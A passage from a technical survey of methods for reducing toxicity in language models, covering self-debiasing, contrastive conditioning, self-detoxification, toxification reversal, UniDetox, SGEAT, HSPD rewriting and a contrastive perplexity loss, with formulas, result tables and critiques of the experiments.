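| 100 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

Schick and colleagues give two main reasons for asking for toxic text and steering away from it, rather than asking for non-toxic text. The first is that models of that generation handled negation badly. The second is that people usually have a reason to write "the following text is not racist", so the text that follows is unlikely to be about an unrelated topic such as sunshine. This may also help explain why toxicity rose when Qian and colleagues introduced their prompts as non-toxic comments. Self-debiasing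 is also less invasive, because any two words that the prefix doesn't make more likely keep their relative probabilities.

Schick and colleagues tested the method on the 1,225 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-2 XL generated one 20-token continuation per prompt using beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at every step. The rates below are the shares of continuations that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

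| Version | Average rate, six attributes (%) | Toxicity rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39.4 | 61.1 | 17.5 |
| Decay constant 10 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 17.6 |
| Decay constant 50 | 20.8 | 34.7 | 19.2 |
| Decay constant 100 | 17.6 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| Keywords only, decay constant 100 | 22.3 | 36.9 | 19.5 |

The weakest setting removed about a quarter of the toxic output with almost no increase in perplexity. The strongest removed more than half, but raised perplexity by about a fifth. In the last row, single words such as "rude", "racist" and "violent" replaced the descriptions. They did slightly worse than the full descriptions did at half the decay constant, so GPT-2 XL seems to benefit from the longer wording.

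A weakness of the formula is that it penalises the absolute rise in a word's probability and ignores the relative rise. If the prefix raises a rare slur's probability from 0.0001 to 0.002, that is a twentyfold increase, but the difference is only −0.0019, so even a decay constant of 100 cuts the slur's probability by just 17%. The same constant cuts the probability of a harmless word that drifts from 0.30 to 0.32 by 86%. Schick and colleagues did find that the method was often too aggressive with harmless words.

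Self-debiasing also has little effect on words the model was already almost certain to choose. If a word starts with a probability of 0.97, the prefix can raise it by 0.03 at most, and with a decay constant of 10 its final probability is still about 0.96. This may be why, at that setting, GPT-2 XL wrote the same repeated death threat with and without self-debiasing when one prompt broke off in the middle of a quoted threat.

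### How much of the effect comes from the description?

The description is supposed to determine whether the subtraction makes the output more or less toxic. If it does, describing polite text instead should make the output more toxic, and a meaningless description should have no effect. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, tested both predictions on GPT-2 Large with about 1,200 challenging prompts. They replaced the six descriptions with opposites such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", then with random letters, and finally with single spaces.

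| Descriptions | Average rate, decay constant 10 (%) | Average rate, decay constant 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Original | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Opposite | 18.7 | 13.0 |
| Random letters | 20.9 | 15.8 |
| Spaces | 22.7 | 19.0 |

Both predictions were wrong. At the higher setting, steering away from "polite" text cut the average rate by 41.6%, compared with 56.2% for the original descriptions. Using random letters gave about half of the full reduction.

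The formula suggests why even a prefix of random letters reduces toxicity. On challenging prompts, the most likely next words are often toxic. Any prefix shifts the probabilities somewhat, and the most likely words tend to shift most in absolute terms. Self-debiasing penalises every word whose probability rises and boosts none, so an arbitrary prefix will suppress some of the top candidates, including toxic ones. If this is right, the description's meaning should matter more when the penalty is gentle. It does matter more at a decay constant of 10, where random letters account for only about a fifth of the reduction. The method is therefore a better example of steering by description at its weak setting than at its strong setting, where toxicity falls further.

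The opposite descriptions worked much better than random letters, perhaps because GPT-2 Large connects phrases about respectful language with the subject of offensive language, without distinguishing which of the two a phrase introduces. Another experiment by Morabito and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They put an instruction to be "positive, polite, respectful" and so on directly before each prompt, with no subtraction. The average rate on GPT-2 rose from 22.2% to 27.3%. On a version of GPT-3, a much larger model, the same instruction reduced it from 11.9% to 7.2%, and the opposite instruction raised it to 32.6%. Self-debiasing might well pass the polarity test on such a model, but Morabito and colleagues could not run it because OpenAI did not give access to GPT-3's full probability distributions.

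Their untreated rate of 22.2% is far below the 39.4% that Schick and colleagues measured. They used a smaller model, but much of the gap is probably due to changes in Perspective API. When Morabito and colleagues repeated one of their tests after an update, the average rate fell from 28.6% to 16.2%. The rate for ordinary toxicity hardly changed, while severe toxicity fell from 36.5% to 5.1%. So only comparisons within each study are reliable.

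Kumar and colleagues also found that a model can recognise an attribute well and still avoid it poorly. With a decay constant of 50, self-debiasing reduced the average scores for the six original attributes by about 50%, close to the original result. For two new attributes, the reduction was only 27% (insults) and 21% (political bias), even though GPT-2 XL had diagnosed insults most accurately, at 72%. They suggest that profanity depends on particular words, whereas a sentence can insult someone using only ordinary ones. In one case the method removed the word "Trump" from a continuation, but the model wrote "the president" instead, and the political bias score went up. They conclude that the algorithm censors words and does not remove bias. This is hard to avoid because the method judges each word before the rest of the sentence is written.

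Self-debiasing sits on rung 2 of the ladder as long as somebody writes the description without looking at scores. The prompting method in *ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests and remedies, instead used scores to shape a plain-language instruction. A language model rewrote a few handwritten instructions over ten rounds, and after each round the researchers kept the five that led to the least measured bias or toxicity.

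### Contrastive conditioning with compressed prompts

Examples can take the place of a description. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, put together a long context of racist, sexist and vulgar snippets and another of kind remarks ("Everyone loves kittens"). For each new word, the model runs on the plain prompt x, on the prompt after the polite context (x⁺) and on the prompt after the toxic context (x⁻). The last two runs give each word a score between 0 and 1:

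$$c(w)=\frac{p(w\mid x^+)}{p(w\mid x^+)+p(w\mid x^-)}$$

The new probability is then proportional to

$$c(w)^{\omega}\,p(w\mid x)$$

where ω sets the strength. A word that is equally likely in both contexts scores 0.5.

This score depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which avoids one weakness of self-debiasing. The rare slur from the earlier example has a probability of 0.002 after the toxic context and 0.0001 after the polite one, so it scores 0.048. At a strength of 1, it loses about nine tenths of its probability relative to a neutral word, whereas self-debiasing removed 17% at its strongest setting. However, contrastive conditioning shifts the probability of almost every word, because it also promotes words that resemble the polite examples.

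The method belongs on the top rung of the ladder because a person judged each snippet to be toxic or polite. But the collection fits on a few pages, and Wingate and colleagues tried only three versions of the toxic context before choosing the longest and most varied.

The toxic context is about 900 tokens long, and GPT-2 can only handle 1,024 at a time. Wingate and colleagues therefore compressed it into a soft prompt, a block of n trained vectors that the model processes as if they were n tokens. Training adjusts the vectors θ so that the model continues any text in nearly the same way after the soft prompt as after the full context h:

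$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid h)\,\|\,q(s\mid\theta)\big)\big]$$

Here s is a passage from a large general text collection, p is its probability after the full context, and q is its probability after the soft prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. Compressing one context took 75,000 training steps, or one to four hours on a single graphics processor.

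The experiments compared the full and compressed contexts on four sizes of GPT-2, using 2,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 25 continuations of each. Expected maximum toxicity fell as the strength increased, and perplexity generally rose. Surprisingly, the compressed contexts reduced toxicity about as well as the full ones or better, and a single soft token often did best, although it replaced 900 real tokens. The compressed contexts also generally had lower toxicity at a given perplexity, so the gain did not come from sacrificing fluency.

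Wingate and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they say they do not fully understand this. They compressed a paragraph about two bakers who like to travel and asked GPT-2 XL questions about it. As compression increased, answers about specific details got worse faster than answers about general themes. A heavily compressed toxic context may likewise keep the general nastiness and lose the particular topics and phrasing. That would remove a problem with toxic examples chosen by hand, which inevitably differ from the polite ones in more than toxicity. The effect also extends beyond toxicity. Given a context full of sentences about cats, GPT-2 mentioned cats in 60% of its continuations of an unrelated opening, and in 69% when that context was compressed to 32 soft tokens.

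The method had a weaker effect on larger models. Wingate and colleagues used each size of GPT-2 to steer every other size, and the smallest was the most effective in every case. The smallest GPT-2 was at chance in self-diagnosis, but steering may not require understanding toxicity. A model may only need to imitate its context to continue a list of insults with another insult, and imitation is easier than answering a question about the list. The comparison also used one fixed strength for all the models. If small models imitate their context more heavily, the same setting would steer more strongly and could also reduce fluency more.

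### Self-detoxification

A toxic version of a model can also be a separate network. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 130,000 toxic texts they had collected from GPT-2 Large, until training converged. On ordinary creative-writing prompts, the fine-tuned model produced stories with an average toxicity of 0.59, compared with about 0.21 for GPT-2 Large. The method is on rung 3 because it needs toxic prompts, which Xu and colleagues picked by Perspective API score.

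To generate a word, GPT-2 Large first picks its k most likely candidates, for example the top ten. The method then gives each candidate w a new probability,

$$P'(w)\propto e^{-v(w)+\alpha u(w)}$$

where u(w) is the raw score from GPT-2 Large, v(w) is the raw score from the toxic model, and α is a mixing coefficient. Xu and colleagues set α to 0 in all their experiments, to get as much control over toxicity as possible. The original model's scores then disappear from the formula. GPT-2 Large decides which words make the list, but its preferences among them have no effect.

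With α at 0, a candidate's new probability is proportional to one divided by its probability under the toxic model. Here is an invented case with three candidates, for which the toxic model's raw scores are 2, 1 and 4:

| Candidate | Original probability | With α = 0 | With α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| friend | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| idiot | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Both settings suppress the insult. But with α at 0, "friend" becomes far more likely than "teacher" only because the toxic model gives it a lower score. The toxic model is still a language model, so it gives high probabilities to ordinary words such as "the" where the grammar requires them, and the formula penalises these words too. With α at 1, high scores from both models would largely cancel out.

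The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, Xu and colleagues reversed the sign, so that tokens with high probability under the toxic model became more likely.

| Prompts | k | GPT-2 Large | Self-detoxification | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 10 | 0.216 | 0.140 | 0.240 |
| Creative writing | 20 | 0.206 | 0.134 | 0.257 |
| Creative writing | 40 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.277 |
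| Toxic | 10 | 0.492 | 0.261 | 0.580 |
| Toxic | 20 | 0.480 | 0.237 | 0.588 |
| Toxic | 40 | 0.470 | 0.242 | 0.596 |

Toxicity fell by about a third on creative-writing prompts, to roughly the level of GPT-2's training text, and by about half on toxic prompts. The extra model made generation about 40% slower.

The experiments lack a control that replaces the toxic GPT-2 Small with an ordinary one. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the toxic training and how much from picking unlikely words in general. Xu and colleagues had found that after toxic prompts, toxic words are among the most likely candidates, so nearly any method that demotes likely words should help there. After creative-writing prompts, toxic words are mostly among the less likely candidates, so demoting likely words should increase toxicity. The reduction on those prompts is smaller, but it is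 therefore better evidence that the toxic training itself helps. Those prompts were also not used to produce the toxic training texts.

How much the method reduces text quality is hard to judge. Xu and colleagues measured only the variety of the words, which at k = 10 rose from 54 to 83 on creative-writing prompts. They took this as a good sign, but a random string of words would also score very well. One of the examples they chose, a continuation of "I want you to hit me", includes the phrase "the process of deciding in such a way I should hit you". A perplexity measurement and results for other values of α would have helped.

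### Toxification reversal

The fourth method starts from a prefix, as self-debiasing does, but it makes the correction inside the network. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 20 attention heads each. An attention head gathers information from the earlier tokens and turns it into a vector at the current position. Leong and colleagues reasoned that if a toxic prefix changes the next word, it must do so mostly through these heads.

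For each new token, the model makes two passes. In the first, it processes the prompt after a toxic prefix ("The following text is abusive, harmful, negative, obscene, racist, rude and toxic:") and after a polite one ("The following text is kind, polite, positive, respectful and supportive:"). At the last token, every head then has a vector v⁻ for the toxic version and v⁺ for the polite one. Their difference is the direction of toxification for that head:

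$$\Delta v=v^--v^+$$

In the second pass, the model processes the plain prompt, and the method moves each head's vector v at the last token in the opposite direction:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\lambda_{\text{norm}}^{a}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{b}\,\Delta v$$

Two scaling factors make the correction stronger in the heads that seem to matter most:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}}=1+\lVert\Delta v\rVert,\qquad \lambda_{\text{sim}}=1+\max\{0,\cos(v,v_{\text{prefix}})\}$$

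The first factor grows with the length of the difference vector, so it is large for heads that respond very differently to the two prefixes. The second grows when the head's current vector resembles v_prefix, its vector at the end of the toxic prefix. The exponents a and b weight the two factors, and Leong and colleagues set them to 0.4 and 0.6. They then rescale the vectors in each layer to restore their original combined length, which keeps them close to what the next part of the network normally receives.

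As an invented example for a single head, let v be (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and Δv be (0, 1), and suppose the cosine similarity to the prefix vector is 0.5. The scaling factors are 2 and 1.5, and with their exponents they multiply to 1.68. Subtracting 1.68Δv from v gives (3, 2.32), which has a length of 3.79. Rescaling to a length of 5 gives about (3.96, 3.06). The second number, which carries the toxic direction, is smaller than it was in v. Rescaling also increased the first number, which had nothing to do with toxicity, but it is still useful because perplexity rose more without it.

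Leong and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each prompt from GPT-2 Large and scored them with their own classifier. They also ran self-debiasing with the same toxic prefix.

| Version | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts (%) | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 38.2 | 11.3 | 84.2 | 11.9 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 10 | 32.3 | 13.2 | 80.6 | 14.2 |
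| Self-debiasing, decay constant 100 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 65.5 | 23.3 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5 | 13.1 | 62.5 | 13.8 |

Toxification reversal reduced toxicity far more than the weak version of self-debiasing did, at almost the same perplexity. It also reduced toxicity slightly more than the strong version, which did much more damage to fluency. The comparison is a little unfair to self-debiasing, which had one combined prefix here instead of the six separate ones that Schick and colleagues used.

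The polite prefix may explain part of the advantage. Leong and colleagues tried the method without it, comparing the toxic version with the plain prompt. On non-toxic prompts, removing the prefix lowered toxicity probability from 17.5% to 15.2% but raised perplexity from 13.1 to 15.8. With the prefix and higher exponents, they reached 15.8% at a perplexity of 13.7. The polite and toxic prefixes begin with the same words and have a similar form, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of the effect that any prefix has on the model. Self-debiasing has no such control, which fits the finding by Morabito and colleagues that random letters could produce half of its effect.

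Leong and colleagues switched the correction off in different layers to find out where it reduces toxicity. Switching it off in the bottom 16 layers, those nearest the input, made little difference. Applying it only in the lower layers had little effect, and removing it from the upper-middle layers eliminated much of the reduction in toxicity. Skipping the bottom 16 layers also cut generation time from 828 to 756 milliseconds per sample.

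Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran toxification reversal on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 challenging prompts. They drew three continuations for each prompt at a low temperature, so the model nearly always picked its most likely words. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 32.1%, so the method also works outside the original setup. But perplexity rose 61%, from 4.1 to 6.6, whereas Leong and colleagues had reported a rise of about 16%. The different prompts and the low temperature may explain some of this difference. Saglam and Kalogerias also tested newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, but did not try toxification reversal on them because they considered it too closely tied to GPT-2.

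Leong and colleagues note that their method can only suppress the kinds of toxicity that the prefix evokes, which are the ones the model learned to associate with words like "abusive" and "rude" during pretraining. Adapting the method to a newer model would not remove this limit. Suppose a model has learned a coded slur from a forum but has never seen anyone call it racist. The toxic and polite prefixes would then make the slur about equally likely, so the difference between them would contain nothing to subtract. For the same reason, they warn that the method may not suit smaller models, which form fewer of these associations.

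## Fine-tuning experiments on model-generated text

Steering a model during decoding requires extra computation for every word. A developer can instead use the contrast once, to generate training texts, and then fine-tune a model on them. The fine-tuned model runs at normal speed without its toxic counterpart. *UniDetox* tested this approach and found that the texts also reduced toxicity in models that were not used to generate them.

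### Writing text with a contrast

The Tokyo group fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on hateful messages and then let the original and the toxic copy write together. At each step, a token's chance of selection depends on the ratio of its two probabilities:

$$P(w)\propto\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p_{\text{toxic}}(w\mid x)}$$

Only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the original model's most likely token are eligible. Without such a rule, the ratio would often favour odd words that are very unlikely under both models.

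Suppose the original model gives "team" a probability of 0.50 and "friend" and "idiot" 0.06 each, while the toxic copy gives them 0.50, 0.02 and 0.24. Dividing the original probabilities by the toxic ones gives ratios of 1, 3 and 0.25, which scale to new probabilities of 0.24, 0.71 and 0.06. "Idiot" is now much less likely than "friend", but "friend" is also more likely than "team". In the original model, "team" was about eight times as likely as "friend". The self-detoxification method of Xu and colleagues has a similar side effect.

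The group sampled 640 texts of up to 256 tokens each, starting from an empty prompt, and used them to fine-tune GPT-2 XL and three larger models, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. Because the contrast is now expressed as ordinary text, all four models can train on it even though they divide words into tokens differently. DExperts, by comparison, needs a toxic model that shares the vocabulary of the model it steers.

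UniDetox depends on human labels, even though nobody labelled the 640 texts. The toxic copy was trained on 25,150 messages from the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset, all labelled "hate" and concerning gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. This puts the method on the top rung of the ladder. The paper mentions toxic text generated by a language model as an alternative, which would move the method down to rung 3 or 4, but the experiments did not test this. The researchers also used a classifier to help choose the length of training, trying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and keeping the number that made GPT-2 XL least toxic on validation prompts.

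### Why the text should push a model away from its toxic copy

The group's argument is about parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let θ be the original model's parameters and τ the change that turned it into the toxic copy, so that the copy's parameters are θ + τ. If τ is small, a first-order Taylor approximation gives the toxic copy's log probability for a text x:

$$\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)\approx\log p(x)+\tau\cdot\nabla\log p(x)$$

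The gradient ∇log p(x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make x more likely. Subtracting gives the contrastive score of the text:

$$s(x)=\log p(x)-\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)\approx-\tau\cdot\nabla\log p(x)$$

One step of fine-tuning on x, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by η∇log p(x). The movement along the toxic direction is therefore

$$\tau\cdot\eta\nabla\log p(x)\approx-\eta\,s(x)$$

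Training on a high-scoring text moves the model's parameters against τ. Contrastive decoding favours such texts, so training on them should resemble subtracting τ from the parameters.

The argument does not guarantee that training on a text with a positive score moves the model mainly away from the toxic copy. In a model with two parameters, if the toxic direction τ is (2, 0) and a text's gradient is (−1, 3), the text scores 2, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the parameters by (−0.1, 0.3). This moves the model away from the toxic copy, but three times as far in a direction perpendicular to τ. The approximation also covers only a single small step, whereas the experiments used thousands.

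τ also reflects the style and subjects of the hateful messages, and the contrastive texts seem to differ from ordinary GPT-2 XL samples in more than toxicity. "Mr" and "Ms" are among the four highest-ranking keywords for the contrastive texts, but neither is in the top 100 for the ordinary samples. "Women" and "man" are in the top 100 only for the ordinary samples. So the contrast may partly teach a model to write like a newspaper and avoid certain subjects. A political classifier also rated fewer of the contrastive texts as left-leaning (45% against 51%) and more as right-leaning (30% against 23%).

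Subtracting τ directly, a method called task arithmetic, worked much less well than UniDetox in the same study. It lowered toxicity probability from 78% to 58% in OPT-6.7B, but only from 53% to 52% in GPT-2 XL, and not at all in LLaMA2-7B. The study capped the perplexity that subtraction could add, which may have kept the method too weak. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that movement against τ explains most of UniDetox's effect.

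### How much does the contrast add?

The evaluation used ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, many of them hateful only by implication. Each model produced 25 continuations per statement. The researchers scored these with Detoxify, an open classifier, and repeated the scoring with Perspective API. As a control, they also fine-tuned the models on plain GPT-2 XL samples generated without the toxic copy.

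The table gives toxicity probability as a percentage for the four groups of subjects that the hateful messages covered. The low learning rate is 0.00001 and the high one is 0.00005.

| Model | Classifier | Untreated | Plain samples, low rate | Contrastive text, low rate | Contrastive text, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Detoxify | 53 | 48 | 46 | 40 |
| OPT-6.7B | Detoxify | 78 | 61 | 55 | 28 |
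| Falcon-7B | Detoxify | 60 | 46 | 42 | 33 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Detoxify | 58 | 57 | 55 | 29 |
| GPT-2 XL | Perspective API | 41 | 36 | 30 | 25 |
| OPT-6.7B | Perspective API | 68 | 48 | 37 | 13 |
| Falcon-7B | Perspective API | 44 | 33 | 20 | 17 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Perspective API | 42 | 42 | 35 | 14 |

The high rate greatly reduced toxicity in every model. The reductions extended to statements about disability, which the hateful messages did not cover. On those statements, the toxicity probability measured by Detoxify fell from 82% to 17% in OPT-6.7B and from 41% to 25% in GPT-2 XL.

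But the plain samples also reduced toxicity. At the low rate, they achieved 71% to 78% of the contrastive text's reduction in GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B when measured by Detoxify, and 45% to 65% when measured by Perspective API. In LLaMA2-7B, plain samples barely changed toxicity on either measure, and the contrastive text did little more by Detoxify's scores.

Even this comparison gives the contrastive runs an advantage, because they lasted 5,000 steps and the plain ones 2,000. The group also trained on a second set of contrastive texts for 2,000 steps at the low rate, with a looser limit on unlikely tokens. Falcon-7B then reached 47%, no better than the 46% from plain samples, while LLaMA2-7B reached 52%, compared with 57% from plain samples. The published results for GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B in this test are almost identical in every column, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

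The experiments include no control for the high rate, which gave the most impressive results. Training for 3,000 steps in batches of eight goes through the 640 texts more than 37 times, and repeating any clean text that often might greatly reduce toxicity. After this training, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B both continued one statement about bisexuality with the same sentence about "a new study released Wednesday", which suggests that they had learned stock phrases. The contrast probably contributes, but the experiments don't show that it causes most of the improvement at the high rate.

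It is surprising that GPT-2 XL became less toxic by training on its own plain samples. If a model samples text without any restriction, the average gradient over that text is zero:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)=\nabla\sum_x p(x)=\nabla 1=0$$

When a model is trained on its own samples, the average gradient at the start of training is zero. The drop in toxicity must therefore come from something else, perhaps the small number of texts, their repetition, or the choice of the least toxic training length. That choice cannot explain the larger drops in OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, because the group reused GPT-2 XL's training length for them. The zero-gradient result doesn't apply to these two models either, since their training text came from a different model. GPT-2 XL's unprompted text was also very clean, with an average Detoxify score of 0.008, against 0.003 for the contrastive text. Training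 a model on almost any text this clean may make it less likely to continue an insulting statement with another insult.

Training on a weaker model's text lowered both models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with or without the contrast. LLaMA2-7B fell from 41.7% to 37.8% after training on plain samples and to 36.3% after the high-rate contrastive run. Falcon-7B lost about five points in both cases. The high-rate run also cut Falcon-7B's distinct two-word score from 0.43 to 0.23, although perplexity improved.

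The method can also make a model that has already been safety-trained more toxic. At the low rate, it raised the toxicity probability of LLaMA2-7B's chat version from 39% to 44% and its perplexity from 3.8 to 14.6. Fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL's text may have undone some of what the chat model had learned from human feedback.

### Filtering a model's own text

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) used self-generated text on a much larger scale and without a toxic copy of the model. In its method, SGEAT, a model writes 100,000 documents, Perspective API ranks them by toxicity, and the model is fine-tuned on the less toxic half. SGEAT belongs on rung 5 because it relies on a classifier to identify the more toxic text.

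In one version, the model writes without a prompt. In another, the opening halves of its least toxic documents serve as prompts for new ones. Wang and colleagues compared both with DAPT and with training on comments that people had marked as non-toxic. These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Training text | Toxicity probability (%) | Perplexity | Average accuracy on nine tasks (%) |
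|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 10.2 | 54.3 |
| Comments marked non-toxic by people | 61 | 11.5 | 54.6 |
| Filtered web pages (DAPT) | 43 | 10.4 | 54.7 |
| Filtered own text, no prompt | 38 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| Filtered own text, clean prompts | 37 | 11.2 | 54.4 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own text reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on web pages did, with a third as many documents, though it raised perplexity more. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a model's own text is more efficient because it covers the kinds of writing the model is most likely to produce. Fine-tuning on comments that people had marked as non-toxic did not help. Such comments can still be fairly rude, and these scored higher for toxicity on average than the filtered documents.

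What the filter contributes is unknown, because Wang and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered samples. In theory it could matter a lot. If K is the set of texts that pass the filter and P(K) is the model's probability of writing one of them, the average gradient over unrestricted samples that pass is no longer zero:

$$\frac{1}{P(K)}\sum_{x\in K}p(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)=\nabla\log P(K)$$

Training then pushes the model towards writing text that the classifier would accept. This holds only approximately for SGEAT, because Wang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens during sampling.

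Only about 2% of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's unprompted documents counted as toxic, so the filter had few to remove. Filtering reduced their average toxicity score from 0.12 to 0.05. Filtered documents generated from a prompt for text that "does not contain" rude language also had a low average score, 0.07, but training on them raised toxicity probability from 59% to 62%. The source of the text therefore appears to matter as well as the filter. The prompted documents were probably less varied than the unprompted ones, and they may have stayed closer to the subject of rudeness.

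SGEAT became less effective as models grew. Untreated models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters were about equally toxic. SGEAT with clean prompts cut toxicity probability from 57% to 30% in the smallest model, but only from 59% to 43% in the largest. Doubling the training text lowered the largest model's toxicity probability to 41%. Training for five passes instead of three lowered it to 39%, but raised perplexity from 7.9 to 9.6.

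When Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model on documents generated by the 1.3-billion-parameter one, the smallest model's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.41, nearly as low as the 0.39 it reached with its own documents. Clean generated text can therefore reduce another model's toxicity without the contrast with a toxic copy that UniDetox uses, at least when both models were pretrained on the same corpus.

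### Rewriting toxic text

A model can rewrite existing toxic text instead of generating new text. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this to clean a corpus before pretraining, using a procedure called HSPD (hierarchical semantic-preserving detoxification).

A 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives each toxic text with an instruction to make it acceptable. While it writes, a method called soft contrastive decoding (SoCD) compares its next-token probabilities with those of a smaller toxic model. A measure of distance between the two distributions, δ, sets the strength of the correction:

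$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

SoCD then selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the rewriting model. The number selected is a fraction α of the vocabulary, but never fewer than ten tokens or more than half the vocabulary. With z and z_toxic for the raw scores from the two models, each selected token gets the new score

$$z'(w)=z(w)-\alpha\,|z_{\text{toxic}}(w)|$$

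All other tokens keep their scores. If δ is 0.5, α is 0.29, and a selected token with raw scores of 6 and 8 drops from 6 to 3.7. Its probability relative to an unselected token falls to about a tenth of its previous value.

The correction adapts to each step, but its size is somewhat arbitrary. Adding the same number to all of the toxic model's raw scores would leave its probabilities unchanged but change the penalties. The penalty also uses the absolute value of the score, so a selected token with a toxic score of −8 is penalized as much as one with a score of 8.

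The model writes 18 versions of each text, three at each of six temperatures. HSPD keeps the version that best combines a low Detoxify score with similarity in meaning to the original. The method relies on human labels because its toxic model was trained on the same hate speech dataset as UniDetox's toxic copy. It also relies on a classifier, Detoxify, which helps rank the versions and also measures the final result.

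Shao and colleagues rewrote texts from the hate speech dataset and fine-tuned existing models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They did not pretrain a model, although their aim is to clean pretraining data. The table gives toxicity probability on ToxiGen, in per cent. Prompt-only rewriting uses the instruction without SoCD.

| Model | Untreated | UniDetox | Prompt-only rewriting | HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
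| GPT-2 XL | 54 | 42 | 48 | 18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79 | 26 | 19 | 16 |
| Falcon-7B | 59 | 31 | 18 | 13 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59 | 28 | 25 | 16 |

HSPD has the lowest figure for every model, and it also reduced toxicity probability from 55% to 20% on the newer LLaMA3.1-8B. But for the three larger models in the table, rewriting with the instruction alone achieved between 79% and 95% of HSPD's reduction, so the toxic model added fairly little.

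The prompt-only figure for GPT-2 XL comes from an ablation in which each text was rewritten once, at a single temperature. Adding SoCD in that setting lowered toxicity probability from 48% to 26%, a much larger effect than in the other models. Choosing the best of three rewrites then raised it to 28% but kept the texts closer to their original meaning. The full procedure reached 18%, perhaps because it had more rewrites to choose from. Shao and colleagues found that SoCD clearly helped when the rewriting model had 3 billion parameters but made almost no difference when it had 7 billion, so a contrast with a toxic model may become unnecessary as the rewriting model improves.

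HSPD reduced fluency and variety. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 in GPT-2 XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 in LLaMA2-7B, and GPT-2 XL's distinct two-word score fell by half. On the subjects used for training, the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that were empty or at most ten tokens long rose from 4.6% to 9.1%. Very short continuations have less room for toxic content, so they may account for a little of the reduction in toxicity.

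Keeping the original meaning is also a problem when it is hateful. In one published example, the source text uses a slur for Jews and states that they are in charge. The rewritten version replaces the slur with "the Jews" and keeps the conspiracy theory. A model trained on such texts may learn to express the same prejudice in more polite words, which a toxicity classifier is less likely to catch.

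## Ablations of the contrastive perplexity loss

UniDetox and HSPD use a toxic model to help write cleaner text, then fine-tune on the cleaner text alone. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Tassilo Klein and Moin Nabi of SAP train on toxic text as well. They give a model several versions of the same sentence, some plain and some abusive, and train it to assign higher perplexity (lower average probability per token) to the abusive ones. The first version of the paper appeared in January 2024. The revised version, published at ACL 2025, includes an ablation that leaves out each side of the contrast in turn.

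### Making the pairs

The starting point is a set of neutral sentences about minority groups from SafeNLP, a dataset that Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah assembled to test language models for prejudice (*An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, 2023).

Klein and Nabi use an uncensored version of Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, to rewrite each sentence several times. They use one prompt that requests a paraphrase and another that requests a paraphrase "in a very toxic way" and specifies that every sentence must be toxic. The plain rewrites are the positive samples and the toxic rewrites are the negative ones, so the wording of the prompt determines which kind a sample is. They illustrate the intended difference with "She acts like a moron" and "I don't like her behaviour".

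Pairs like this should differ mainly in toxicity, because two versions of one sentence at least share a subject. But a chatbot prompted to write a very toxic version may also use slang and exaggeration, and training would then discourage those too.

Each training step randomly samples a few plain and a few toxic versions of a sentence. Training makes one pass through the data and uses LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

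### How the loss works

Let φ(x) be the model's perplexity on a sentence x, P the set of plain versions and N the set of toxic ones. The method first averages the perplexities of the plain versions:

$$c=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\phi(x)$$

Every sentence, plain or toxic, then gets a score for how close its perplexity is to this average. The score is 1 at the average and shrinks towards 0 further away:

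$$a(x)=e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}$$

The loss compares the scores of the two groups:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_{x\in P}a(x)}{\sum_{x\in P}a(x)+\beta\sum_{x\in N}a(x)}$$

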